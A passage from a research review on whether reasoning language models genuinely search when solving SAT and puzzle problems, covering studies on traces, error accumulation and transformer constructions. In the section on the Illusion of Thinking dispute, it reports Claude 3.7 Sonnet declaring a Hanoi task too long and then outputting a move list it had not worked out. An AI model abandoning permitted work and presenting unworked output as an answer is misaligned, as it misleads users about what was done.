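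Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 such problems until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks did no better than chance. With five arms, for example, they found the right path about one time in five. When the researchers started them down a random arm, the networks nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not the goal was there. But even small networks solved the task when trained to write the path backwards from the goal. So the networks had the capacity for the task, but writing the path in the usual order had kept them from learning it.

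Another remedy was to hide the earlier part of the answer during training, to stop the networks relying on it. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually the networks could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the remedy was unreliable, but still treats it as evidence that the training method was at fault.

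This is a separate problem from small errors adding up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error about 87% of the time, but a model that detects an error can go back. A model that never learned how to choose an arm gains little from going back, since its next choice is also a guess. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that such a model has to continue from its own wrong first token, which can cause a series of further mistakes.

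The satisfiable formula from the matched pair has the same shape as the star graph. Its clauses are (not a or b), (not a or c), (not b or c), (a or d) and (a or not d). Suppose a training text gives only the witness: a true, b true, c true. Once a is given, b and c each follow from a single clause. But a has to be true because making it false leads to a conflict over d, and that conflict doesn't appear in the text. A model trained on many answers like this could become very good at unit propagation and still have to guess the first value.

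A trace that includes the failed attempt removes this difficulty. It can set a to false, write out the conflict, and then set a to true, so the reason for the choice appears before the choice. Similarly, Bachmann and Nagarajan explain that their result does not contradict proofs that written steps make hard tasks learnable, because the useful steps in their task would have had to come before the first node, and the training text did not include them. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against models that answer immediately than against reasoning models. It does explain why polished solutions, with the dead ends removed, might be poor training material for search. A model trained on full traces could still learn a different shortcut, predicting a contradiction wherever traces usually contain one. Hazra and colleagues suspected essentially this about training on longer traces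 without reinforcement learning.

### Training on the form of reasoning

Reasoning models write in very similar ways. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models commonly begin their working with "Okay" or "Alright", and that the switch into reasoning mode depends largely on the word "Okay". Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which spreads such habits. This raises the question of how much of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the habits themselves.

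Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, counted phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if", in 16,710 successful R1 traces and found an average of 93.5 per trace. They then instructed GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to solve problems in this style, and kept only the traces that reached the correct answer. They trained three smaller models on 18,242 of these imitations and, for comparison, on the same number of real R1 traces. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

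| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o traces in R1's style | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| The same, with wrong final answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |

The imitations worked almost as well as the originals for the two smaller models, and even traces with wrong answers helped. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, the imitations raised Qwen's score from 5 problems to 14, while R1's traces raised it to 16. GPT-4o solved only 5 when writing in the same style, so Qwen can hardly have got its new ability from GPT-4o's mathematics. More likely, Qwen already knew enough mathematics and learned from the traces to work at greater length and check its work.

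The experiment supports a weaker claim than the study's title, however. GPT-4o did work on each problem, and the filter removed its failures. Lippmann and Yang point out that even in the version with wrong answers, the reasoning up to the answer was still correct, and they say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. They also did not train a model on correct GPT-4o solutions written in its normal style, so the gain could come partly from training on good working of any kind.

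Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, supply something close to that comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short, conventional solutions, and its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on 4,618 long traces from the reasoning model QwQ raised it to 89.2%. They then damaged the long traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each damaged set. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

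| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0 |

Changing the content of the steps did little harm, but changing how they were ordered and connected wiped out the gain. Both findings had limits. Replacing every digit lowered the average to 2.7%, and the model kept more than half of its improvement when the researchers disturbed only a third of the steps.

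The keyword results are a problem for the simplest version of the imitation view. Removing the words that make a trace sound thoughtful lowered accuracy by about three points. Keeping those words without the connections between steps produced the empty imitation that sceptics describe, and it brought no benefit. The model trained on traces with 67% of their steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy was lower. After training on shuffled traces, over 92% of the model's responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

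Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, state the imitation view in its most general form. They agree that writing a trace improves answers, but they doubt that the trace leads to the answer by any logic. It may only make the right answer a more probable continuation. The training data contain many examples of people working through problems, so a model may reproduce the habits found there, and passages that we can interpret as reasoning may be accidental. In their experiments, accuracy stayed high even when models were trained on traces swapped between problems.

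They also reject the explanation that Hazra and colleagues gave for R1's success. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards the final answer and ignores the steps, so Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect the steps to become more valid. They add that the training divides the reward evenly among the tokens, which encourages long output whether or not the extra text helps. If they are right, the length of R1's traces is poor evidence of search. Hazra and colleagues can still answer the first point by saying that a model with faulty steps tends to miss the reward. But that pressure toward valid steps is weaker when a model can often reach the right answer by other means, as it nearly always can on a yes-or-no question about a very dense formula.

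Another of their arguments concerns the "aha" that R1 sometimes writes. When a person says it, something has changed in that person's mind, but R1 has no such hidden state, and the word affects its next step only by adding a token to the text. This is a fair objection to reading the word as a sign of insight, but it does not count against search, which needs no hidden state if the text records the current values and the choices still to try.

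### Whether structure is only form

Li and colleagues found that models tolerate wrong operations in their training traces but not a broken order of steps. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the first result as support for their view. A defender of the search view can reply that the order of steps may be what a search procedure consists of. The DPLL procedure specifies only what to do after a decision, a propagation or a conflict, and the rest comes from the clauses of the particular formula. A model that learned when to check a result and when to go back could have learned a similar kind of procedure, even from traces full of wrong numbers. Qwen could already do arithmetic before this training, so it did not need to learn that from the traces.

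This reply also changes what the other experiment means. Lippmann and Yang treat how often a model backtracks as a matter of style. They may well be right about how often a model writes "let me go back" in a SAT problem, but not about which choice it goes back to. In the DPLL run on the five-clause formula, the solver sets a to false only after both b and c have led to a conflict. If we moved the backtracking step ahead of the conflict, every line would still read naturally, but the run would no longer contain a reason for abandoning a.

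The reply holds only if a model that has learned the right order of steps also fills in the right content when it meets a new formula. The faulty run in the previous section followed the proper order and still went wrong because it kept two old values. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lippmann and Yang tested their models on SAT, and both measured correct answers rather than valid steps. R1's printed trace is better evidence on this point, because in it R1 correctly ruled out a whole branch, which takes more than the right order of steps.

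## What each view predicts

Hazra and colleagues argue that R1 has learned to search, while Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that such a model's trace leads logically to its answer. These positions conflict less than they seem, because "search" can describe a model's answers, its written trace, or the computation inside the network.

### Three meanings of "search"

Search in the answers means that the model answers correctly whenever a solver would, regardless of the formula's wording or density. Search in the trace means that each written step follows from the clauses and the earlier steps, and that the steps together justify the answer. Search in the computation means that the network internally tracks an assignment, works out what it forces, and revises it after a contradiction, whether or not any of this appears in the text.

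Each of these can hold without the others. Correct answers, for example, can come from a lookup table. Four variables allow 24 different two-literal clauses, and so about 16.8 million formulas. A program could store a witness or the word "unsatisfiable" for each formula. It would answer as well as a perfect solver without writing any steps or trying any assignments. With ten variables, nobody could build the table because it would need about 10⁵⁴ entries. This is one reason to test models on new formulas that are not too small.

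A model can also write a valid trace without using it to reach its answer. For example, it might have memorized the six-step DPLL run on the five-clause formula from the first section. It could write out the run perfectly and still answer "satisfiable", which contradicts the run. If we changed (not b or not c) to (not b or c), it would write the same conflict, even though the conflict would no longer exist.

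For computation without the rest, recall the BERT that Zhang, Li and colleagues set by hand to solve logic puzzles without writing any steps. If someone changed its output so that it always said "yes", it would still derive the right consequences internally, but its answers would ignore them. (Its puzzles need no backtracking, but the same could happen in a network that backtracks.)

In practice the three are connected. A model that writes valid runs for thousands of new formulas has no existing runs to copy, so it must somehow compute each step from the clauses. But it may not hold the whole search internally, because it can read the current values from its own text and work out only the next step.

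Hazra and colleagues base their argument on R1's answers and traces. Kambhampati and colleagues dispute the interpretation of the trace as search, and they explicitly set aside research on how the trace's tokens help the model. They can therefore accept that R1's answers are good without taking a position on its internal computation.

### Five tests

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) set out what the search view predicts in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. If a model carries out something like a solver's procedure, its accuracy should stay about the same when a problem is changed in ways that preserve the logic, and should fall mainly when the problem's structure gets harder. The table extends this to five tests and to both sceptical views.

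| Test | Learned search | Answers from cues | Imitation of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Both answers usually right | Same answer to both, so one is wrong | Similar traces for both, whatever the edit changed |
| Logically irrelevant changes | Little effect on accuracy | Accuracy shifts if the cue shifts | Accuracy falls when the problem looks unfamiliar |
| Structural difficulty at equal length | Accuracy falls as chains lengthen or branches multiply | Accuracy depends on how well the cue works | Accuracy depends more on familiarity |
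| Validity of written steps | Steps mostly valid; a bad step tends to spoil the answer | Answer does not depend on the steps | Steps often invalid even when the answer is right |
| Problems larger than those in training | Decline as errors accumulate | Success only while the cue still works | Familiar-looking traces that no longer cover the problem |

These predictions are tendencies, and some need qualifying. Learned search, for example, still allows some instability. A DPLL solver that takes variables in order of appearance follows a different path when the clauses are shuffled, so a model with a limited number of tokens might finish on one ordering and not on another. Over many formulas, such differences should roughly cancel out. Adding clauses that don't affect the answer also gives a model more chances to misread something.

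Structural difficulty means different things in different problems. Es-sebbani and colleagues use 2-SAT and vary how far a model must follow the implications to reach a contradiction, among other things. Because solvers handle 2-SAT easily, the researchers regard a model's failure there as "a reasoning gap, not a search gap". Success on 2-SAT, such as R1's, is only weak evidence of backtracking.

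The two sceptical views are compatible, since a model could take its answer from a cue and then write a trace that imitates the style of reasoning. Imitation doesn't imply bad answers either, because according to Kambhampati and colleagues even an invalid trace can help. Checking the steps is therefore the best way to tell imitation from search, while matched pairs are better for exposing cues.

Some common arguments therefore don't show whether a model is searching or matching patterns. High scores on very dense formulas and words such as "wait" and "backtrack" are not evidence of search, since a model can produce both without searching. The absence of such words is not evidence against search either, because a network may search without writing out the steps.

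### Errors that add up

A model that searches can still collapse on large problems, so a collapse doesn't show that the model was never searching. Suppose a model gets each search step wrong with a probability of 1% and never corrects an error. It would complete 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 300 steps with a probability of about 5%, even though it followed the same procedure throughout.

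Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability p, then the chance of completing a run falls to s after

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore move the collapse a long way.

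The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with number values and asking them to keep a running total, which required no planning. Without written reasoning, models became less accurate as the run went on, and more so when the researchers planted errors in the earlier answers. Earlier errors did not have this effect on reasoning models. In a single turn, R1 could execute over 100 steps and GPT-5 over 2,100, whereas DeepSeek V3 without written reasoning could not execute four.

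Errors can also cluster at a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the winning strategy for two puzzles and measured the error rate at each step. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of checkers swap places, most steps had almost no errors, but on the larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. One such step more than halves the chance of solving the puzzle, however reliable the other steps are.

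This also matters for proposed remedies. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, by asking for each move separately and choosing it by a vote over repeated answers. If each answer is right 99% of the time and a move needs a four-vote lead to be chosen, a wrong move is chosen only about once in 100 million steps. But voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one, and at Pushkin and Abbé's hardest steps it was not. The million-move result is also evidence about single steps, since outside software passed on the state and counted the votes.

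### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument from collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), an Apple paper that tested R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles that can be enlarged step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there.

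Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

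The most widely shared reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was partly a joke. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen later admitted that the text was full of errors, The Decoder reported. But it correctly objected that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models down for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which is impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases. They answer that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

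Lawsen also attributed the failures to output limits, but at ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. In another retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no output reached the limit. A better explanation is that models stop early. When Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR reran the Hanoi test for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens once there were nine or more disks. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves that it had not worked out. Stopping early would explain why the models wrote less on larger puzzles.

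Giving up cannot fully explain why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. They took this as a sign of a weakness in reasoning. But asking for fewer moves at a time does not correct errors, and one wrong move still ruins the run. Eight disks take 255 moves, so a model with a 1% chance of error on each move would finish only about 8% of the time.

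Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first error in an eight-disk solution came at around move 40, long before any output limit. That is good evidence against output limits as the cause, but accumulating errors would also produce it. At a constant error rate of 2.5%, the first error comes at move 40 on average, and fewer than one run in 600 reaches the end without one. They also had R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model's most probable next move can still be wrong.

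Another of their findings is harder to explain by a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made an error before move 50 with twelve. If every move were equally likely to be wrong, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles. Either the larger puzzle made each move less reliable or, as Chan's rerun suggests, Claude was no longer working out the moves.

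The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because once a model has the algorithm, each move is determined and the model never has to try a move and undo it. Sinha and colleagues therefore interpret the collapse as a failure to execute a plan rather than a failure to reason. This interpretation only partly supports the search view, because a solver also has to execute its steps reliably.

River Crossing can require real search, depending on the size of the boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini solved it for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three. With the larger boat, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the long solution repeats a short routine. With five pairs and the smaller boat, there are very few solutions, and a solver has to search for one. Gemini's success with 100 pairs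 is therefore weak evidence about whether models search, as are the Hanoi failures.

Some collapses are evidence against search. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to models that choose what looks best at each step, without looking ahead, and rarely recover from an early mistake. Finding the first error therefore helps show whether a model was searching. A model that misreads a clause may be searching unreliably, but one that takes only legal steps and never reconsiders a bad early choice is not searching in the relevant sense.

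Newer models can handle harder problems before they collapse. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong and blamed a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have. Kambhampati agreed that newer models appear to get further, but thought that most of the time they still had not learned the underlying algorithm. The improvement fits both accounts, since better training could make each step more reliable or supply more examples of long solutions.

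### Guesses inside a search

Chan's more basic objection is that critics treat reasoning as all or nothing. People catch balls without solving equations, and mathematicians rely on intuition. On this view, anyone with limited time uses rules of thumb that have worked before, and what matters is how widely those rules apply.

Search and pattern matching can be combined. SAT solvers search for solutions, but they choose variables by rules of thumb that exploit regularities in formulas. A language model might likewise guess values from learned patterns and then check them against the clauses.

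If we add the clause (not a or e) to the satisfiable formula of the matched pair, "not a" occurs in three clauses and "a" in two, so a solver that tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible starts by making a false. This leads to a conflict over d, so the solver goes back, makes a true, and derives b, c and e. The bad guess adds a few steps to the solver's search, whereas a model that kept the first guess would return a wrong answer.

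If models combine guesses with search, the search view can be right even if they don't work like DPLL. Under this view, the clauses determine which guesses the model keeps, so a misleading pattern should mostly make the trace longer. If models instead answer from cues, the guess determines the answer, so the same pattern should make the answer wrong. Under the imitation view, the trace contains checks whose results do not determine what the model does next. Kambhampati's own proposal, "approximate retrieval", lies between pattern matching and reasoning, though he places it closer to pattern matching.

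If a model searches only some of the branches, its answers should be much more reliable when it produces a satisfying assignment than when it reports that none exists. It can find an assignment without covering every branch, but when it finds none, "unsatisfiable" is a guess because the unexplored branches might contain one.

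## Whether a transformer can carry out search and learn it from examples

A model such as R1 can search only if transformers are capable of it, and Pan and colleagues proved that they are. Their proof describes a mechanism in enough detail to build the network and run it. Whether training leads a network to such a mechanism is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly in small networks, where they control all the training data and can examine the internal activity.

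### A transformer built to search

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compare the current token with the earlier ones and collect information from those that match best. The network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and the heads compare tokens using a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

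Pan and colleagues showed that these comparisons are enough to carry out DPLL. For any limit p on the number of variables and any limit on the number of clauses, there is a transformer with seven layers and five heads per layer that decides every 3-SAT formula within those limits. It writes at most p × 2^(p+1) tokens before it answers, and its number of parameters grows only as p². The bound on parameters matters because only finitely many formulas fit within the limits, so a large enough network could store the answers.

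The construction represents each clause by a vector with one entry per literal, which is 1 if the clause contains that literal and 0 otherwise. For the five-clause formula from the first section, the entries stand for a, b, c, d, not a, not b, not c and not d, in that order. The clause (not b or not c) is therefore (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Another vector represents the current assignment, with a 1 for every literal that is not yet false. If a, b and c are true and d has no value, this vector is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The dot product of the two vectors is the number of literals in the clause that can still be true. Here it is 0, so the assignment conflicts with the clause.

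The table gives this count for all five clauses at two points in the DPLL run.

| Clause | Only a is set (true) | a, b and c are true |
|---|---|---|
| (not a or b) | 1 | 1 |
| (not a or c) | 1 | 1 |
| (not b or not c) | 2 | 0 |
| (a or d) | 2 | 2 |
| (a or not d) | 2 | 2 |

A count of 1 means that only one literal can still satisfy the clause. When only a is set, the first two clauses have a count of 1. Adding their vectors marks b, c and "not a", and removing the variables that already have a value leaves b and c, the two literals that unit propagation forces. To test whether the formula is already satisfied, the network uses another vector that marks only the literals known to be true, and checks that every clause contains at least one of them.

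An attention head can make these comparisons for all the clauses at once. The bound on the length of the trace therefore does not depend on the number of clauses, and the network cannot skip a clause as R1 did when it considered only 47 of 48. The remaining layers choose the next token by going down a list of priorities. The network writes "SAT" if every clause is satisfied. Otherwise, if there is a conflict and a decision left to undo, it writes a token for backtracking. The rest of the list covers the other cases.

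The network takes the current assignment from the tokens written since the last backtracking token, so the trace must list the surviving values again after each backtrack. Repeating the values makes the trace longer, but it rules out R1's error of using a value that should have been erased. It also explains the form of the bound, since a search tree over p variables has fewer than 2^(p+1) nodes and each list has at most p values.

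To check this, Pan and colleagues wrote a tool called PARAT, which turns a program of array operations into the parameters of a transformer. They built a network for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses and tested it on 102,000 random formulas with 4 to 20 variables, all near the threshold density. The network was right every time. The worst-case bound on trace length for 20 variables is about 42 million tokens, but the longest trace had fewer than 500.

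The network can still handle only formulas of limited size, because its vectors have a fixed number of entries and because it uses attention to find the smallest count among all the clauses. Attention computes a weighted average, which is close to the minimum only if a certain scaling factor is large. Pan and colleagues set this factor to 20. Below 17.5 the network made mistakes, and it made more on formulas with more variables.

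### Learning from solver traces

An existence proof doesn't show whether training would find such a network, so Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 70 million and 160 million parameters, far smaller than R1. Each training set contained 500,000 formulas with their DPLL traces, and half of the formulas were satisfiable. The formulas had 6 to 10 variables in some sets and 11 to 15 in others.

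The formulas came from three generators. One drew clauses uniformly at random, one favored certain variables and signs, and one produced matched pairs that differed in a single literal. The density was always near the threshold, so the clause count was of little use as a cue.

On new formulas of the sizes seen in training, the networks gave the right verdict at least 99.1% of the time, whichever generators produced the training and test formulas. The BERT model described earlier often failed when the generator changed, but it had to answer without writing any steps. Memorization cannot explain the networks' accuracy, because Pan and colleagues count more than 10⁵⁶ formulas with just six variables.

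The traces are stronger evidence of search than the verdicts. Pan and colleagues checked whether every token in a trace obeyed the rules of DPLL, allowing decisions and deductions in any order. Between 86.1% and 99.4% of the traces passed, depending on the training and test sets. Because the formulas were new, a trace that passed amounts to a search written out in text.

The lowest figure comes from networks trained on the skewed formulas and tested on matched pairs with 11 to 15 variables. They still gave the right verdict 99.8% of the time, so nearly 14% of their traces contained an invalid step but ended correctly. Many invalid steps don't affect a yes-or-no verdict. For example, wrongly abandoning a branch doesn't change the verdict if the branch contains no witness. The prediction that an invalid step tends to make the answer wrong is therefore weaker for verdicts than for witnesses.

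These networks learned from a solver's traces, including every dead end. R1's developers instead rewarded correct final answers. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn backtracking by imitation, but not that rewarding correct answers would teach the same procedure.

### Why the trained networks failed on larger formulas

The networks' accuracy dropped sharply on formulas outside the range of sizes in their training data. Pan and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned a general algorithm for formulas of any size. A sceptic might go further and say that they had learned no algorithm, only patterns that hold for formulas of a familiar size.

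The network built with PARAT carries out DPLL by construction, but it works only up to a fixed number of variables. Failure on larger formulas therefore doesn't show that a model has no algorithm, since it may have one that works only up to a certain size.

Something about the larger formulas must have made the individual steps less reliable, because the accumulation of errors over longer traces would have made only a few more of them invalid. In the best case for 11 to 15 variables, 98.7% of the traces were entirely valid. Judging by the PARAT network's longest traces, a trace for 20 variables should be a little over twice as long as one for 13. At a constant error rate per token, about 97% of the longer traces would still be valid.

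One possible explanation is the length of the text. A transformer receives information about each token's position, and it may handle positions badly if they did not occur in training. A formula with ten variables takes at most 176 tokens, and the PARAT network's traces for that size had fewer than 140. If the training traces were about as long, the training data for a network trained on 6 to 10 variables included hardly any text beyond 315 tokens. A 20-variable formula takes at least 328 tokens before the trace begins. Unfamiliar variable names are not the cause, because Pan and colleagues renamed the variables in training so that all twenty names occurred.

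The length limit may also have contributed. The networks could handle 850 tokens in total, and a 20-variable formula can leave fewer than 500 for the trace. Pan and colleagues counted an unfinished trace as wrong, so a network that searched correctly but less efficiently than the one built with PARAT could have failed by reaching the limit before it finished.

The networks more plausibly learned a procedure tied to the problem sizes and text lengths they were trained on. This is a limitation, because a solver runs the same program for ten variables as for a million. But it differs from relying on surface features, which should also make a network fail on problems of the same size from a different generator. These networks did not fail on such problems.

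### Search decisions that depend on the history

A solver's next step depends only on the clauses, the current assignment and the choices still to try, but a language model's context also contains the whole history of the search, including the branches it has abandoned.

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers trained on solver traces ignore this history. They used satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and a density of 4. A separate program did the unit propagation, reported any conflict, wrote out the current state and carried out the backtracking. The transformer, with about 6 million parameters, only had to choose the next variable and value or signal a backtrack. Without the separate program, it solved almost none of the formulas.

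The researchers found 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. The transformer's preferred action was the same in only 71% of the pairs. Some of the differences are not mistakes, because two different variables can both be reasonable choices. But when the researchers looked only at the decision whether to backtrack, it also depended on the history.

To fix this, they hid earlier steps from each step but left the formula and the current state visible. The table gives the percentage of formulas solved.

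| Training | Tested with the full history | Tested with the current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 5,000 whole traces | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Transformer with earlier steps blocked, same traces | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary transformer, 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0 |
| Simpler network, single states | not tested | 99.2 |

The fall from 16.5% to 4.8% is weak evidence by itself, because the ordinary transformer had never seen a state without its history. The pairs with identical states are stronger evidence. The last two rows show that the decision is easy to learn once the history is removed. Hiding random parts of the history during training or keeping only the last three steps did not help.

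The transformer that was blocked from reading earlier steps solved only 28.9% of the formulas when those steps remained in the text. Phua and colleagues traced this to token positions, which went beyond the range seen in training as the text grew. This supports the suspicion that text length contributed to the failures in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

The way a trace records the state of the search also affects accuracy. In a simpler experiment, a transformer had to visit every node of a tree and return to the parent once it had visited all the children. It had to gather the list of visited children from many places in the trace, and its accuracy fell roughly exponentially with their number. Writing the list out again at each step solved the problem. The traces in Pan and colleagues' construction likewise write out the assignment again at each step. This may be one reason their networks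 learned so well, though those networks also had a hundred times as many traces and much smaller formulas.

R1 writes ordinary prose and does not restate the full assignment after each backtrack. Its use of an old value for variable 3 looks like a related error, in which earlier text influences a step that should depend only on the current state. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing a language model's context and rebuilding the state at each decision, but they did not test this on a large model.

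### Learning the parts of a modern solver

CDCL is harder to imitate than DPLL because the solver also has to learn clauses from its conflicts. In *Large Language Models in SAT Reasoning*, Hyner, Dušek and colleagues trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on 1.2 million traces from a basic CDCL solver. They split the solver's work into a main loop, unit propagation and conflict analysis, and each trace covered one call to one of these procedures. The network could issue a command to read the current assignment or the list of clauses, and an outside program inserted the requested data into the text.

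The next table shows the percentage of solver traces that a network trained on all three procedures reproduced exactly. Its training formulas had 5 to 15 variables.

| Procedure | 5–15 variables | 16–25 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 99.6 | 87.7 |
| Unit propagation | 96.9 | 65.0 |
| Conflict analysis | 94.3 | 47.1 |

The network did much better on unseen sizes than the sharp failure in the earlier experiment would suggest, perhaps because it did not itself have to keep track of the state. But each figure is for a single call. Solving one of the smaller formulas takes on average about 8 calls to the main loop, 11 or 12 to unit propagation and 4 to conflict analysis. If the errors were independent, the network would reproduce only about half of these runs in full. For the larger formulas, with about 25 calls to unit propagation, it would reproduce fewer than one run in ten thousand.

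An inexact copy can still be a correct step, so these estimates are pessimistic. Hyner and colleagues did not report how many formulas the network solved. Traces for the larger formulas averaged 3,858 tokens, close to the network's limit of 4,096, so some may not have fitted.

Training an existing language model on a small number of traces has had much less effect. In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve SAT problems while marking and repairing each conflict. They kept 496 traces whose final assignments satisfied the formula and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a control model on the same traces with the conflicts and repairs removed. On 40 new puzzles, the model trained on the full traces twice marked a conflict and revised its assignment, while the control never did.

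The evidence is too weak to support Dixit and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanism of backtracking can be passed on in this way. If training had no effect, two repairs among the 80 responses would both fall in the first group about a quarter of the time. A repair also counted only if the response included a particular conflict marker, which the control model had never seen in its training traces. Dixit and colleagues give no figures on whether either model solved the puzzles.

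The one trace they print gives a further reason for doubt. The model sets x3 to false because the first constraint requires it, then finds that this violates the second constraint. It backtracks and sets x3 to true, which violates the first. Since x3 was the only variable with a value, the second constraint must simply require x3 to be true. If the model read both constraints correctly, the formula is unsatisfiable and no repair was possible. All the training traces ended in a satisfying assignment, so the model had seen many repairs but had never seen a formula shown to be unsatisfiable. This is close to what the imitation view predicts, since the model follows the steps of backtracking in the right order but doesn't respond properly to what the clauses imply.

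A more successful approach gives the model only the part of the search that requires guessing. In cube-and-conquer, one procedure repeatedly splits a hard formula in two by choosing a variable and setting it to true in one half and false in the other. A CDCL solver then works on the pieces. Good choices of variable make both halves much easier to solve, but bad ones nearly double the work.

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the variable on which to split a formula. They first trained it on a larger model's choices. Then they ran a solver briefly on the halves that each candidate variable produced, and trained the model to prefer variables that eliminated many clauses and led to few decisions and conflicts. They tested it on 100 competition formulas with up to 600 variables, including a third that a standard CDCL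 solver could not solve in 24 hours.

In five attempts of up to 30 minutes each, the model and solver together solved 53 formulas at least once. The best hand-written rule also solved 53, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 50 when it chose the variables. The same small model had solved 46 before this training, so the solver accounts for most of the result. Repeated attempts also favor a model, whose choices vary between runs, over a rule that always makes the same choice.

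Still, the model learned something useful about formulas far larger than any that R1 can handle alone, without having to propagate, detect conflicts or backtrack. A model can therefore be good at guessing without being good at tracking consequences, which is a reason not to infer one skill from the other when a model does both in the same text.

### What a network trained on 2-SAT computes

A valid trace is good evidence that a network computed the steps, but it does not show how the network did so. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They propose what these numbers represent, then test the proposal by changing some of them.

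Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) give the most complete account of how a transformer solves a satisfiability problem in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" without writing any steps, and it was right on 99.76% of new formulas. Half the formulas in both the training and test sets were satisfiable.

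The first layer parses the formula. At the second literal of each clause, attention combines both literals into a representation of the clause. The second layer then evaluates the formula. Almost all of its effect on the answer comes from 34 neurons, each of which becomes active when particular assignments satisfy the formula. High activity in any one of them is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". Together they cover the 32 possible assignments to five variables.

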